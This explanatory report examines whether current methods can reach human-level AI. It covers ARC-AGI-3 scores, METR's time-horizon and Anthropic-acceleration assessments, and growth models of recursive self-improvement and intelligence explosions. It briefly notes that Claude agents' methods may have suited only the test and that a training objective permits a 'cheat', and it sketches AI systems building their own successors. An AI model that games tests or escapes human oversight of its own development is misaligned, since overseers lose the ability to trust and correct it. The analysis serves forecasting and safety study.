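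The best models scored under 1 percent when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent on the standard setup, ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3 percent on that setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

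The two setups differ in what the model can remember. On the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and compresses the older parts of a long conversation instead of dropping them. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
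|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The adapted scores suggest that the model can work out almost all of these games, and that it fails on the standard setup mostly because it loses track of what it has learned. OpenAI had seen the same thing in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels when its reasoning was preserved.

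The adapted score is the fairer measure for the claim about learning from little experience, because a person who kept nothing from one minute to the next except their own notes would also struggle on the standard setup. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage on that setup, and a capable worker does know what to write down. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to stay ahead of machines in this kind of efficiency.

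This is strong evidence that present methods can learn an unfamiliar task quickly. It is weaker evidence about the hundred-thousand-fold gap in training text, since the model has already been trained on all that text before its first game. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard Astra as AGI. Playing a game doesn't change the model's parameters, so without saved notes it would start the next game with nothing learned from the last.

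### New concepts and the physical world

Genewein and colleagues use the term *abstraction barrier* for the difficulty of forming new concepts from raw data. Language models learn mainly from text, which already contains useful concepts that people have formed, such as mass, infection and inflation. A system that could only rearrange those concepts might do a great deal of science but stall where progress required a new one.

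ARC-AGI-3 provides a little evidence on whether a new idea is still missing. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for the objects, rules and plans in each game. In a separate trial where it could run code, it started a maze game by writing a program to find its way around. It then added rules for fighting guards, modelled the moving patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened. In doing so, it built a model of an unfamiliar world from observation. However, the designers made the games from elementary notions that a language model already has, and the observations contain no noise. A proper test would use noisy measurements and require a concept that nobody has named.

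Yann LeCun, who helped invent modern neural networks, thinks text contains too little information for an AI to reach human-level intelligence by learning from it alone. In 2024 he estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, based on 16,000 waking hours at around 20 million bytes a second. That was around 50 times the text used to train the largest language models of the time. Much of what a child sees is repetitive, so the useful difference is probably smaller, but text does leave out a lot that children learn by looking.

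LeCun set out an alternative in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). The system would learn a *world model*, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. Predicting every pixel of a video is hopeless, because nobody can foresee how each leaf on a tree will move, so the system predicts a summary instead. In its simplest form, training reduces

error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

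where x is what the system has seen, y is what comes next, E turns a scene into a summary, and P predicts the later summary from the earlier one. This lets E ignore the leaves. It also permits a cheat, since the error is zero if E gives every scene the same summary, and the training method has to prevent that. Samuel's checkers program had the same weakness when its score could drift towards something useless and constant.

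Meta tested the approach in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms in laboratories absent from its training data could then use its predictions to pick up and move objects. The result shows that the method can work for simple handling, but not that language models need it. The definition of human-level AI used in this report excludes physical work, so LeCun's objection matters here only if people also rely on physical understanding for intellectual work. They probably need it to design a hinge but mostly don't for tax law.

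### Byrnes's "brain in a box"

Steven Byrnes, who studies AI safety, thinks a single missing idea explains all the gaps. In *My AGI safety research* (Byrnes, 2026), published in December, he traces human intelligence to a large, fairly uniform learning algorithm centred on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He considers this algorithm different from language models and more powerful. In the 2025 edition, he argues that nobody knows how it works, but that someday someone will reverse-engineer it or reinvent something similar, which will lead to AGI and then superintelligence.

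The scenario takes its name from the phrase "brain in a box in a basement". Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, recalls that people once commonly expected a small team with very little compute to take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within days, weeks or perhaps months. He still expects something like this. A language model becomes useful early because it imitates people who already know things. A brain-like algorithm would have to work everything out for itself, so it would look like a toy until it was nearly finished. People would therefore have little warning, and little research would remain by the time the system looked capable.

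Biology gives his starting point some support. When researchers rerouted the optic nerves of newborn ferrets, the part of the cortex that normally handles sound learned to process vision. In people born blind, the visual cortex can help with reading Braille. So one kind of tissue can learn very different things. But this doesn't show that the tissue's learning algorithm is simple enough for a small team to find, or that machines need it.

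The predicted speed is also open to doubt. People take about twenty years to become capable adults, even though the finished algorithm is running the whole time. A machine that learned a hundred times faster would need 73 days, which fits Byrnes's timescale. But it could keep up that pace only on text and simulations, because learning faster doesn't shorten experiments in the physical world.

If Byrnes is right, the known-methods reading is wrong. No benchmark can test an algorithm that nobody has found, so the evidence has to be indirect. His view implies that language models will keep failing at something important no matter how much developers enlarge and tune them.

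### Long tasks, and tasks that are hard to score

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's *time horizon* as the time people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tracks this measure. If models lack something they need for sustained work, their time horizons should eventually stop growing.

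Progress has not stalled so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the time horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. On coding and optimisation, models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

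METR's estimate of how quickly time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's figures to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if the people METR timed were unusually fast or slow. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

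These tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can check the answers, so METR also tried tasks that need judgment. In one, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In another, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But models are improving here too. A year earlier, models were clearly below METR's bar for designing tests, and newer models such as Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", though a design can apparently pass it without being worth using.

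Results on ordinary office work are similar. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that, at an 80 percent success rate, horizons estimated from METR's data are 33 times longer than those OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google's.

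Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress*, objects that critics confuse AI being worse at some tasks with AI not improving at them. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to score, because checkability is a matter of degree and skills learned on checkable tasks carry over to others. He accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly.

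Todd is right to distinguish a lag from a ceiling, and the distinction counts against Byrnes, whose view predicts a ceiling. But the evidence that judgment is improving steadily is much thinner than the evidence on coding. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks that require judgment to remain difficult to establish. For now, a two-year lag would look much the same as the approach to a ceiling.

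### Could AI find the missing idea?

Even if an idea is missing, AI may be able to find it without people. Mathematics is the best place to look for original work by AI, because a model can't have copied the proof of an open problem from its training data. A high score on problems with known answers is weaker evidence of originality. This includes the 98 percent that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems.

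There are many examples of the stronger kind. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, which dates from the 1970s. According to the conjecture, if a network of points and lines stays connected when any one line is removed, some collection of closed loops uses every line exactly twice. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof, formalised in Lean, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups. The hundreds of manuscripts in their list came from an unreleased OpenAI model, which solved or made progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (October 2026).

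These results show that language models can do more than repeat what they have read. Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the model had tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. So it made progress on about one in eleven, which is a surprisingly high rate for open problems. The failures did little harm because a bad proof can be caught and discarded. For example, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because of a sign error.

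A new way to learn is harder to find this way. The model starts with an exact statement of the conjecture, but nobody has stated what a replacement for the transformer should look like, and that problem may need restating before it can be solved. Checking is also far more expensive. If a system proposed 4,000 learning algorithms, testing them at $10,000 each would cost $40 million. If the benefit appeared only in large models, as much of the transformer's did, and each test cost $1 million, the total would be $4 billion.

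A promising idea can also perform poorly at first. Around 2005, neural networks did worse than rival methods on many tasks, and a program that kept only the highest-scoring methods would probably have dropped them. Someone has to persist with such an idea through years of poor results, which takes the kind of judgment METR found lacking.

Todd is more hopeful. He thinks finding more efficient learning algorithms is probably itself a checkable task, and so could happen in as little as a year. He has a good case for learning from few examples, because "reach this score from 100 million words" is an exact target that any proposed algorithm can be tested against. A machine has already discovered a reinforcement learning rule that beats the hand-written ones, although people chose the form it could take. His argument is weaker for continual learning, because testing whether a system still learns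 well after a year on the job may take most of a year, unless a simulation can stand in for the job.

DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis has suggested a test of this deeper kind of originality. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The Free Press Journal describes the proposal in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026).

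The date is a clever choice because many of the parts were already available. Einstein had noticed in 1907 that a person in free fall feels no gravity. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was turning by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's theory could explain, so the system could check a candidate theory by calculation. The system would still have to supply the idea that gravity is the curvature of space and time, which no one had posed as a problem to be solved.

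A pass would be hard to dismiss, provided that no later text had leaked into the training data and nobody who knew the answer had steered the system. A failure would be weaker evidence, because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models train on, and the system might fail because it had too little training data.

A similar test would fit the handover reading more closely. Developers could train a model on text from before June 2017, when the transformer paper appeared, give it the computers of that time, and ask it for a better way to process language. The model would have to decide which experiments were worth the computing time, unlike a physicist checking Mercury's orbit.

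## Observations inside AI companies

AI companies already use their own models to help develop the next ones. In this case, the whole company improves, including its staff, models, code and computers.

Eric Drexler argues in *The Reality of Recursive Improvement* that recursive improvement really happens through a network of people and specialised tools, in which each tool takes over some routine work and makes more ambitious work practical. He contrasts this with what he calls the legacy view, in which one program edits itself until it becomes superintelligent. One of his examples is automatic differentiation, which calculates how a change in each parameter would affect a neural network's error. Researchers once had to derive these calculations by hand for each family of networks. After Theano and similar programs took over the job, many more people could build neural networks.

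Many of the newer tools are AI systems that benefit from the research they speed up, so the process is recursive, but people are still part of it. Drexler expects only a small gain from removing one bottleneck but a revolution from removing all of them. He also argues that no single tool has to be general, because general ability can emerge from how people and programs combine the tools.

This is a good description of current AI research, and it resembles Hanson's view that technology improves through many small contributions. But it makes the handover reading harder to test, because when people and machines improve a model together, we can't tell from the result which of them supplied the ideas. Faster research isn't enough evidence of a handover, since compilers also speed up AI research and nobody expects them to do it alone. To test the reading, we need to know which parts of the work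 machines have taken over.

### Code and experiments at Anthropic

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that by May Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The true share may be higher because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's code. Other automatic tools wrote some of the remaining lines.

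In the second quarter, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. If a model uses three lines where an engineer would use one, the count rises but nothing more gets done. Some of the extra code also does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the fixes would have taken a person four years. They were useful, but less valuable than four years of the company's most important work.

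Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated what eight times as much code implies for research. If each line is as good and concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

Anthropic's staff gave a higher figure. In a March poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median estimate was that they produced four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Under one literal reading, described in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if all its technical staff could work four times as fast, including in meetings. The post calls a gain that large very unlikely, and Anthropic itself expects that the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier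 Anthropic survey and objected to its sample size and framing, noting that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

Experiments with a fixed goal give firmer evidence. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The 52-fold speedup is weak evidence about real training runs, because it depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. AlphaEvolve, working on code that Google's engineers already used at scale, cut Gemini's training time by about 1 percent.

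In another project, agents also decided which experiments to run. The problem was whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much of a performance gap it closed:

share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the weak supervisor's performance, and the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, recovering 23 percent of the gap would mean a score of 64.6, and 97 percent would mean 79.4. Two researchers recovered 23 percent in about a week, while Claude agents recovered 97 percent using 800 hours of combined running time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another.

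The comparison is uneven because the agents had 800 hours, or twenty working weeks, while the two researchers had about two weeks between them. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, perhaps because some of the agents' methods suited only the test. Still, the agents designed every experiment themselves, while people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule. The division of labour was roughly the same in AlphaEvolve, but these agents had a much more open-ended problem.

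### Measuring research taste

Choosing problems takes research taste, the ability to judge which questions, experiments and results are worth pursuing. Anthropic has tried to measure a small part of it:

1. It collected real sessions in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing.
2. It found 129 moments at which the researcher took an unhelpful detour before getting back on course.
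3. Various Claude models saw only the work before the detour and proposed a next step.
4. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step.

Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51 percent of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

This does not mean that Claude has better judgment than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. A decent chess player who saw only a champion's blunders could often suggest a better move. Anthropic also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and there the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time. Suppose that every research decision belonged to one of these two kinds,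 and that a share s were of the first kind. Claude would then win half of all comparisons if

0.64s + 0.20(1 − s) = 0.5

which gives s ≈ 0.68. Researchers would have to be choosing badly about two-thirds of the time for Claude to be their equal.

The rise from 51 to 64 percent is more informative because both models faced the same moments, but it amounts to about 17 extra wins, so chance may explain part of it. The decisions were also small, and each came within an investigation that someone had already thought worthwhile. Whether a company should spend two years on a new kind of network is a much larger decision, and a judge would have to wait much longer to score it.

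Anthropic thinks models may learn research taste the way they learned to explain jokes, which they did badly at first. That could be right, but models can learn about jokes from a huge number of examples, whereas AI research has produced very few ideas as important as the transformer.

Later in the year, Anthropic proposed that the public should be able to track how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the agents, and how companies allocate their compute. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also gives a snapshot of these measures inside the company. Any figure for the share of research that AI leads depends heavily on what counts as leading. The agents in the supervision project led it in the sense that they designed every experiment, but they did not choose the problem.

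### OpenAI's research intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

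By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by staff in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total running time had been less than the staff's working time. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. These figures measure how much researchers use agents, and the benefit could be much smaller. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but researchers' supply of compute had grown too.

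The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of research work. Output of every type had grown since January, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

That fraction may understate the agents' part in planning, since a one-line suggestion to drop an approach can matter more than thousands of lines of code. But OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. When a task is well defined, somebody has usually already had the idea behind it, so a system could be an excellent research intern and still be unable to find a missing breakthrough.

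### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has carried out the most thorough outside check on claims like these. While Kinniment and colleagues tested public models on set tasks, other METR staff examined whether Anthropic's own progress had sped up and how much of the change was due to AI. They published the results in November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

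METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) adds that METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

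The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores had risen before and after October 2025.

| Basis of estimate | Recent pace compared with earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9× (95% interval 1.5–2.8×) |
| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1–2.9× |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4× |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2×; 1.3× or 3× would not surprise it |

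Anthropic made about two years of progress in one year, twice the earlier pace. The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Changing other assumptions, such as how difficulty varies across tasks, gives the wider range, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would make its recent progress look too fast. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case the lower figure may be the misleading one. Evidence from unreleased models favours a real change in pace. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by a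 return to the old pace, but that the internal models rule this out. Including the internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

All of these figures concern well-specified tasks whose answers a program or a model can grade. Progress on work that needs judgment may have sped up less.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though it calls this figure substantially uncertain. On the simplest reading, if the pace has doubled, it would have risen by only 20 percent without AI. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but it thinks other factors probably played a large part in late 2025.

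Anthropic's staff did not agree on the answer. One researcher told METR that coding a single idea used to take a day or two, which discouraged some experiments, and that with AI they try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Brinsa notes that METR treated these polls as very loose evidence. Even if the estimates were accurate, an experiment that takes an afternoon to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

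Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that METR's share for AI is too high. Training compute is only part of what a company uses, and researchers also need compute to test ideas. Tadepalli borrows a model in which

progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers more productive, their company has a strong reason to buy them more compute for experiments, and some of the acceleration in progress then comes from that compute. If both labour and compute double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would raise it by only 46 percent. Taking this into account, Tadepalli attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI.

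The objection seems sound, although the two estimates partly answer different questions. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting because a company cannot keep doubling its research compute as easily as it can copy a program.

Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable motive, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment, and the METR team was not unanimous. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of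 how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

### Commercial interest

Companies that sell AI have an obvious reason to exaggerate. Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited Anthropic's June figures, which appeared days after the company filed to go public. A claim that Anthropic's product is starting to build its own successor could make the shares more attractive.

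Anthropic also has a reason to understate the effect. Its safety policy sets a threshold that the company reaches when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that it had passed that level, Brinsa reports. METR used other figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 on one leading indicator. Chan and Huamani (2026) quote METR's view that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

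METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the early-warning threshold in July. In its stock-market filing, Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, interprets METR's findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* as showing that Anthropic has already met it. Anthropic has incentives both to overstate and to understate the acceleration, so possible exaggeration is not a good enough reason to dismiss it. METR's estimate deserves more weight than any figure Anthropic chose to publish on its own.

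### Three futures

Anthropic describes three ways that things could go from here:

1. *Progress stalls.* The cause could be missing research judgment, which only a new idea such as a different architecture would supply, or a shortage of chips or electricity.
2. *AI does most of the work, and people steer it.* People continue to choose research directions and judge results, and each of them directs far more work than before.
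3. *AI systems build their own successors.* The supply of compute then determines the pace, along with how quickly the systems find ways to use it more efficiently. People mostly oversee the systems and check their work.

The first future would count against the known-methods reading if it were caused by a lack of judgment, but not if it were caused by a shortage of electricity. The second is compatible with reaching human level by known methods, but people would still be setting the direction. Only the third would confirm the handover reading.

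Anthropic thinks its evidence points to the second future. The company argues that the acceleration should compound even if Claude never acquires good research taste. Compounding requires the human part of the work to keep shrinking or speeding up. Suppose that people's decisions take up 5 percent of the time on a project and never get any faster. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would run 20 times faster, and no further improvement in AI could raise that figure. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into it, because its staff have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. They also have many more ideas and projects than the company can pursue, which makes choosing well more important.

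### Faster research and the missing idea

A faster pace shows that AI saves researchers a great deal of work, but not whether that work will lead to human-level intelligence. A company moving twice as fast will sooner reach either human level or a plateau, depending on whether known methods are enough. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That makes an immediate plateau less likely, but a missing idea might not show up as a bottleneck until researchers have tried the alternatives.

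Speed could also help people find such an idea. Suppose that each untested idea has one chance in a thousand of being a breakthrough. A team that tests 100 a year has about a 10 percent chance of finding one, and a team that tests 500 has about a 39 percent chance. AI would deserve part of the credit for a breakthrough found this way, but people would still have supplied the idea. The calculation also assumes that the breakthrough is among the ideas people think of testing, and that a small test would reveal it.

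The finding most relevant to the handover reading is that, as METR understands it, AI cannot yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life", which suggest to METR that such contributions could come soon. Until they do, the doubled pace is evidence about people and AI working together, with people choosing most of the problems.

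An AI company could test the handover reading much more directly by giving its agents a fixed amount of research compute for six months and letting them choose every project. Over the same period, a team of people with AI assistants would use the same amount of compute on projects it chose. Both groups would then test their best ideas in a large training run. If the agents' ideas helped as much as the other team's, the people would have contributed little that the agents lacked.

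## Models of whether the feedback loop speeds up or stalls

If AI doubles a company's pace of research, the pace might double again, or the gain might come only once. A better AI does more research, which produces a still better AI, but each improvement tends to take more research than the last. Growth models compare the strength of these two effects.

### When AI does only part of the research

AI below human level can do some research tasks, and people have to do the rest. If AI did 80 percent of a project instantly, the project would go only five times faster under Amdahl's law, because people would still need as long as before for the other 20 percent.

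The limit is less strict if automated work can partly replace human work, for example if a thousand cheap experiments can make up for one well-chosen experiment. Tadepalli gives a formula for the ceiling:

maximum speed-up = (1/s)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of tasks that only people can do, and σ measures how easily one task can replace another. If σ is 0, no task can replace another, and a human share of 0.2 gives a maximum factor of 5. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli takes from an Epoch AI model, the same share gives a maximum of about 62.

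If ideas keep getting harder to find and research effort has a fixed ceiling, such as five times its starting level, progress speeds up for a while and then slows. Progress keeps accelerating only if AI keeps taking over the tasks that people still do. With σ at 0, going from 80 to 90 percent automation doubles the ceiling from 5 to 10, and going from 90 to 95 percent doubles it again, the same proportional gain as automating the first 50 percent of the work.

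Tadepalli uses METR's data on how long 96 tasks take people to estimate how fast the human share of the work is shrinking. He assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. Under that assumption, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work people still do. On his central estimates, the ceiling rises about elevenfold each time the total amount of research done doubles, and a twofold rise would be enough.

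A high ceiling helps only if there is enough AI labour to reach it. A fixed stock of chips does less on each task as it is spread over more of them, so AI must also become more efficient. The central estimate is that each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely above the factor of 2 that the loop needs.

Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs, and both conditions held in 49 percent of them. He warns against treating this as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. An intelligence explosion occurred in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress, but in 85 percent of those in the fastest fifth.

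His figure for the shrinking human share is less certain than it looks. METR's tasks mostly have checkable answers, and a model that could do a month of programming might not be able to do a month of choosing research directions.

### The growth equation

A simpler model applies once AI can do all AI research. A system that can do this is probably already close to human level, so the model, like Good's argument, mostly concerns what happens after AI reaches that level. But most published estimates use this model, and it clearly shows what the feedback loop needs to keep going.

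Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much research a given amount of compute can do. If the stock of chips is fixed, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, so research effort grows in proportion to A. Two other numbers matter:

- λ is the return to effort. It is usually below 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.6, doubling the effort raises progress by about 52 percent.
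- β is how fast ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth that the same effort produces by about 29 percent.

Putting these together gives

growth rate of A ∝ (effort)^λ × A^(−β) = A^(λ − β)

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) derives an equivalent equation from Charles Jones's 1995 model of economic growth. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ − β), so growth speeds up if λ is larger than β and slows down if it is smaller. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling of A takes a year.

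| | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.35, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in growth rate per doubling of A | up about 7% | down about 10% |
| Time for A to grow a thousandfold | 7.5 years | 17 years |
| Time for A to grow a millionfold | 11 years | 64 years |
| Long-run behaviour | Infinite after 15 years | Slower and slower growth, without a ceiling |

The infinity is a sign that the equation stops applying before then. Ord isn't sure anyone in the field expects A to actually become infinite. He also points out that the equation treats improvement as continuous, while AI development happens in rounds that may each take months or years. If every round takes at least some minimum time, A cannot become infinite by any fixed date, however much each round adds, though it could still grow faster than exponentially.

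Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson offer a partial reply in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Better algorithms have made training runs and experiments more efficient in the past, so the rounds could get shorter. Ord accepts that this could happen for a while but expects training time to eventually reach a minimum.

### Slowing down without stopping

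When λ is 0.35, returns diminish and the growth rate keeps falling, but A still eventually passes any level. The growth rate falls by only 10 percent with each doubling of A, so each doubling takes longer than the last, but A always doubles again. By contrast, Chalmers's example has a ceiling because its gains halve with each generation.

A true plateau therefore needs a further assumption. One option is a limit K on how good the software can get:

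growth rate of A = k(1 − A/K)

where k is the initial growth rate. Growth is nearly exponential while A is small and stops as A approaches K, which gives an S-shaped curve. Genewein and colleagues expect something like this in any finite system, but say that nobody knows where the curve would flatten for AI research. Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, likewise treat the distance to the limits of software as a separate assumption from the return to research.

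A plateau could also come from a shortage of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme case:

ability = min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Better algorithms raise ability only until A reaches T, and after that they are useless without a larger training run. This would fit the evidence that the largest algorithmic gains of the past depended on growing scale.

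Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find may therefore show that self-improvement will be slow, but it is not enough to show that progress will stop short of human level. A system that needed 64 years to improve a millionfold might look stuck to anyone who watched it for only a few years. Whether it was really stuck would depend on K or the supply of compute, and the return to research does not determine either.

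### Estimates of the return to research

Measuring λ and β separately is hard, but whether growth speeds up depends only on their ratio, r = λ/β, which economists call the return to research. Growth speeds up if r is above 1. The two cases in the table have returns of 1.2 and 0.7.

If software has been improving at a steady rate, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort, both measured on a logarithmic scale. For example, if efficiency and research effort both triple each year, r is 1.

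Tadepalli collects several estimates, including his own, those from Forethought, a 2024 estimate for computer chess by Ege Erdil and colleagues, and two that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill published in 2025.

| Estimate | Central value of r | Range | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | none given | 1–4 | Software progress in several areas, compared with growth in research effort |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision |
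| Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Cost of running models at a fixed score, combined with training efficiency; AI company staff |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges include 1. If β is 0.5, growth slows by 6 percent with each doubling of A when the return is 0.83, and speeds up by 36 percent when it is 1.89. The six rows of estimates are also not fully independent. Davidson and Houlden say that their paper and Eth and Davidson's both draw heavily on the same 2024 work by Besiroglu and colleagues.

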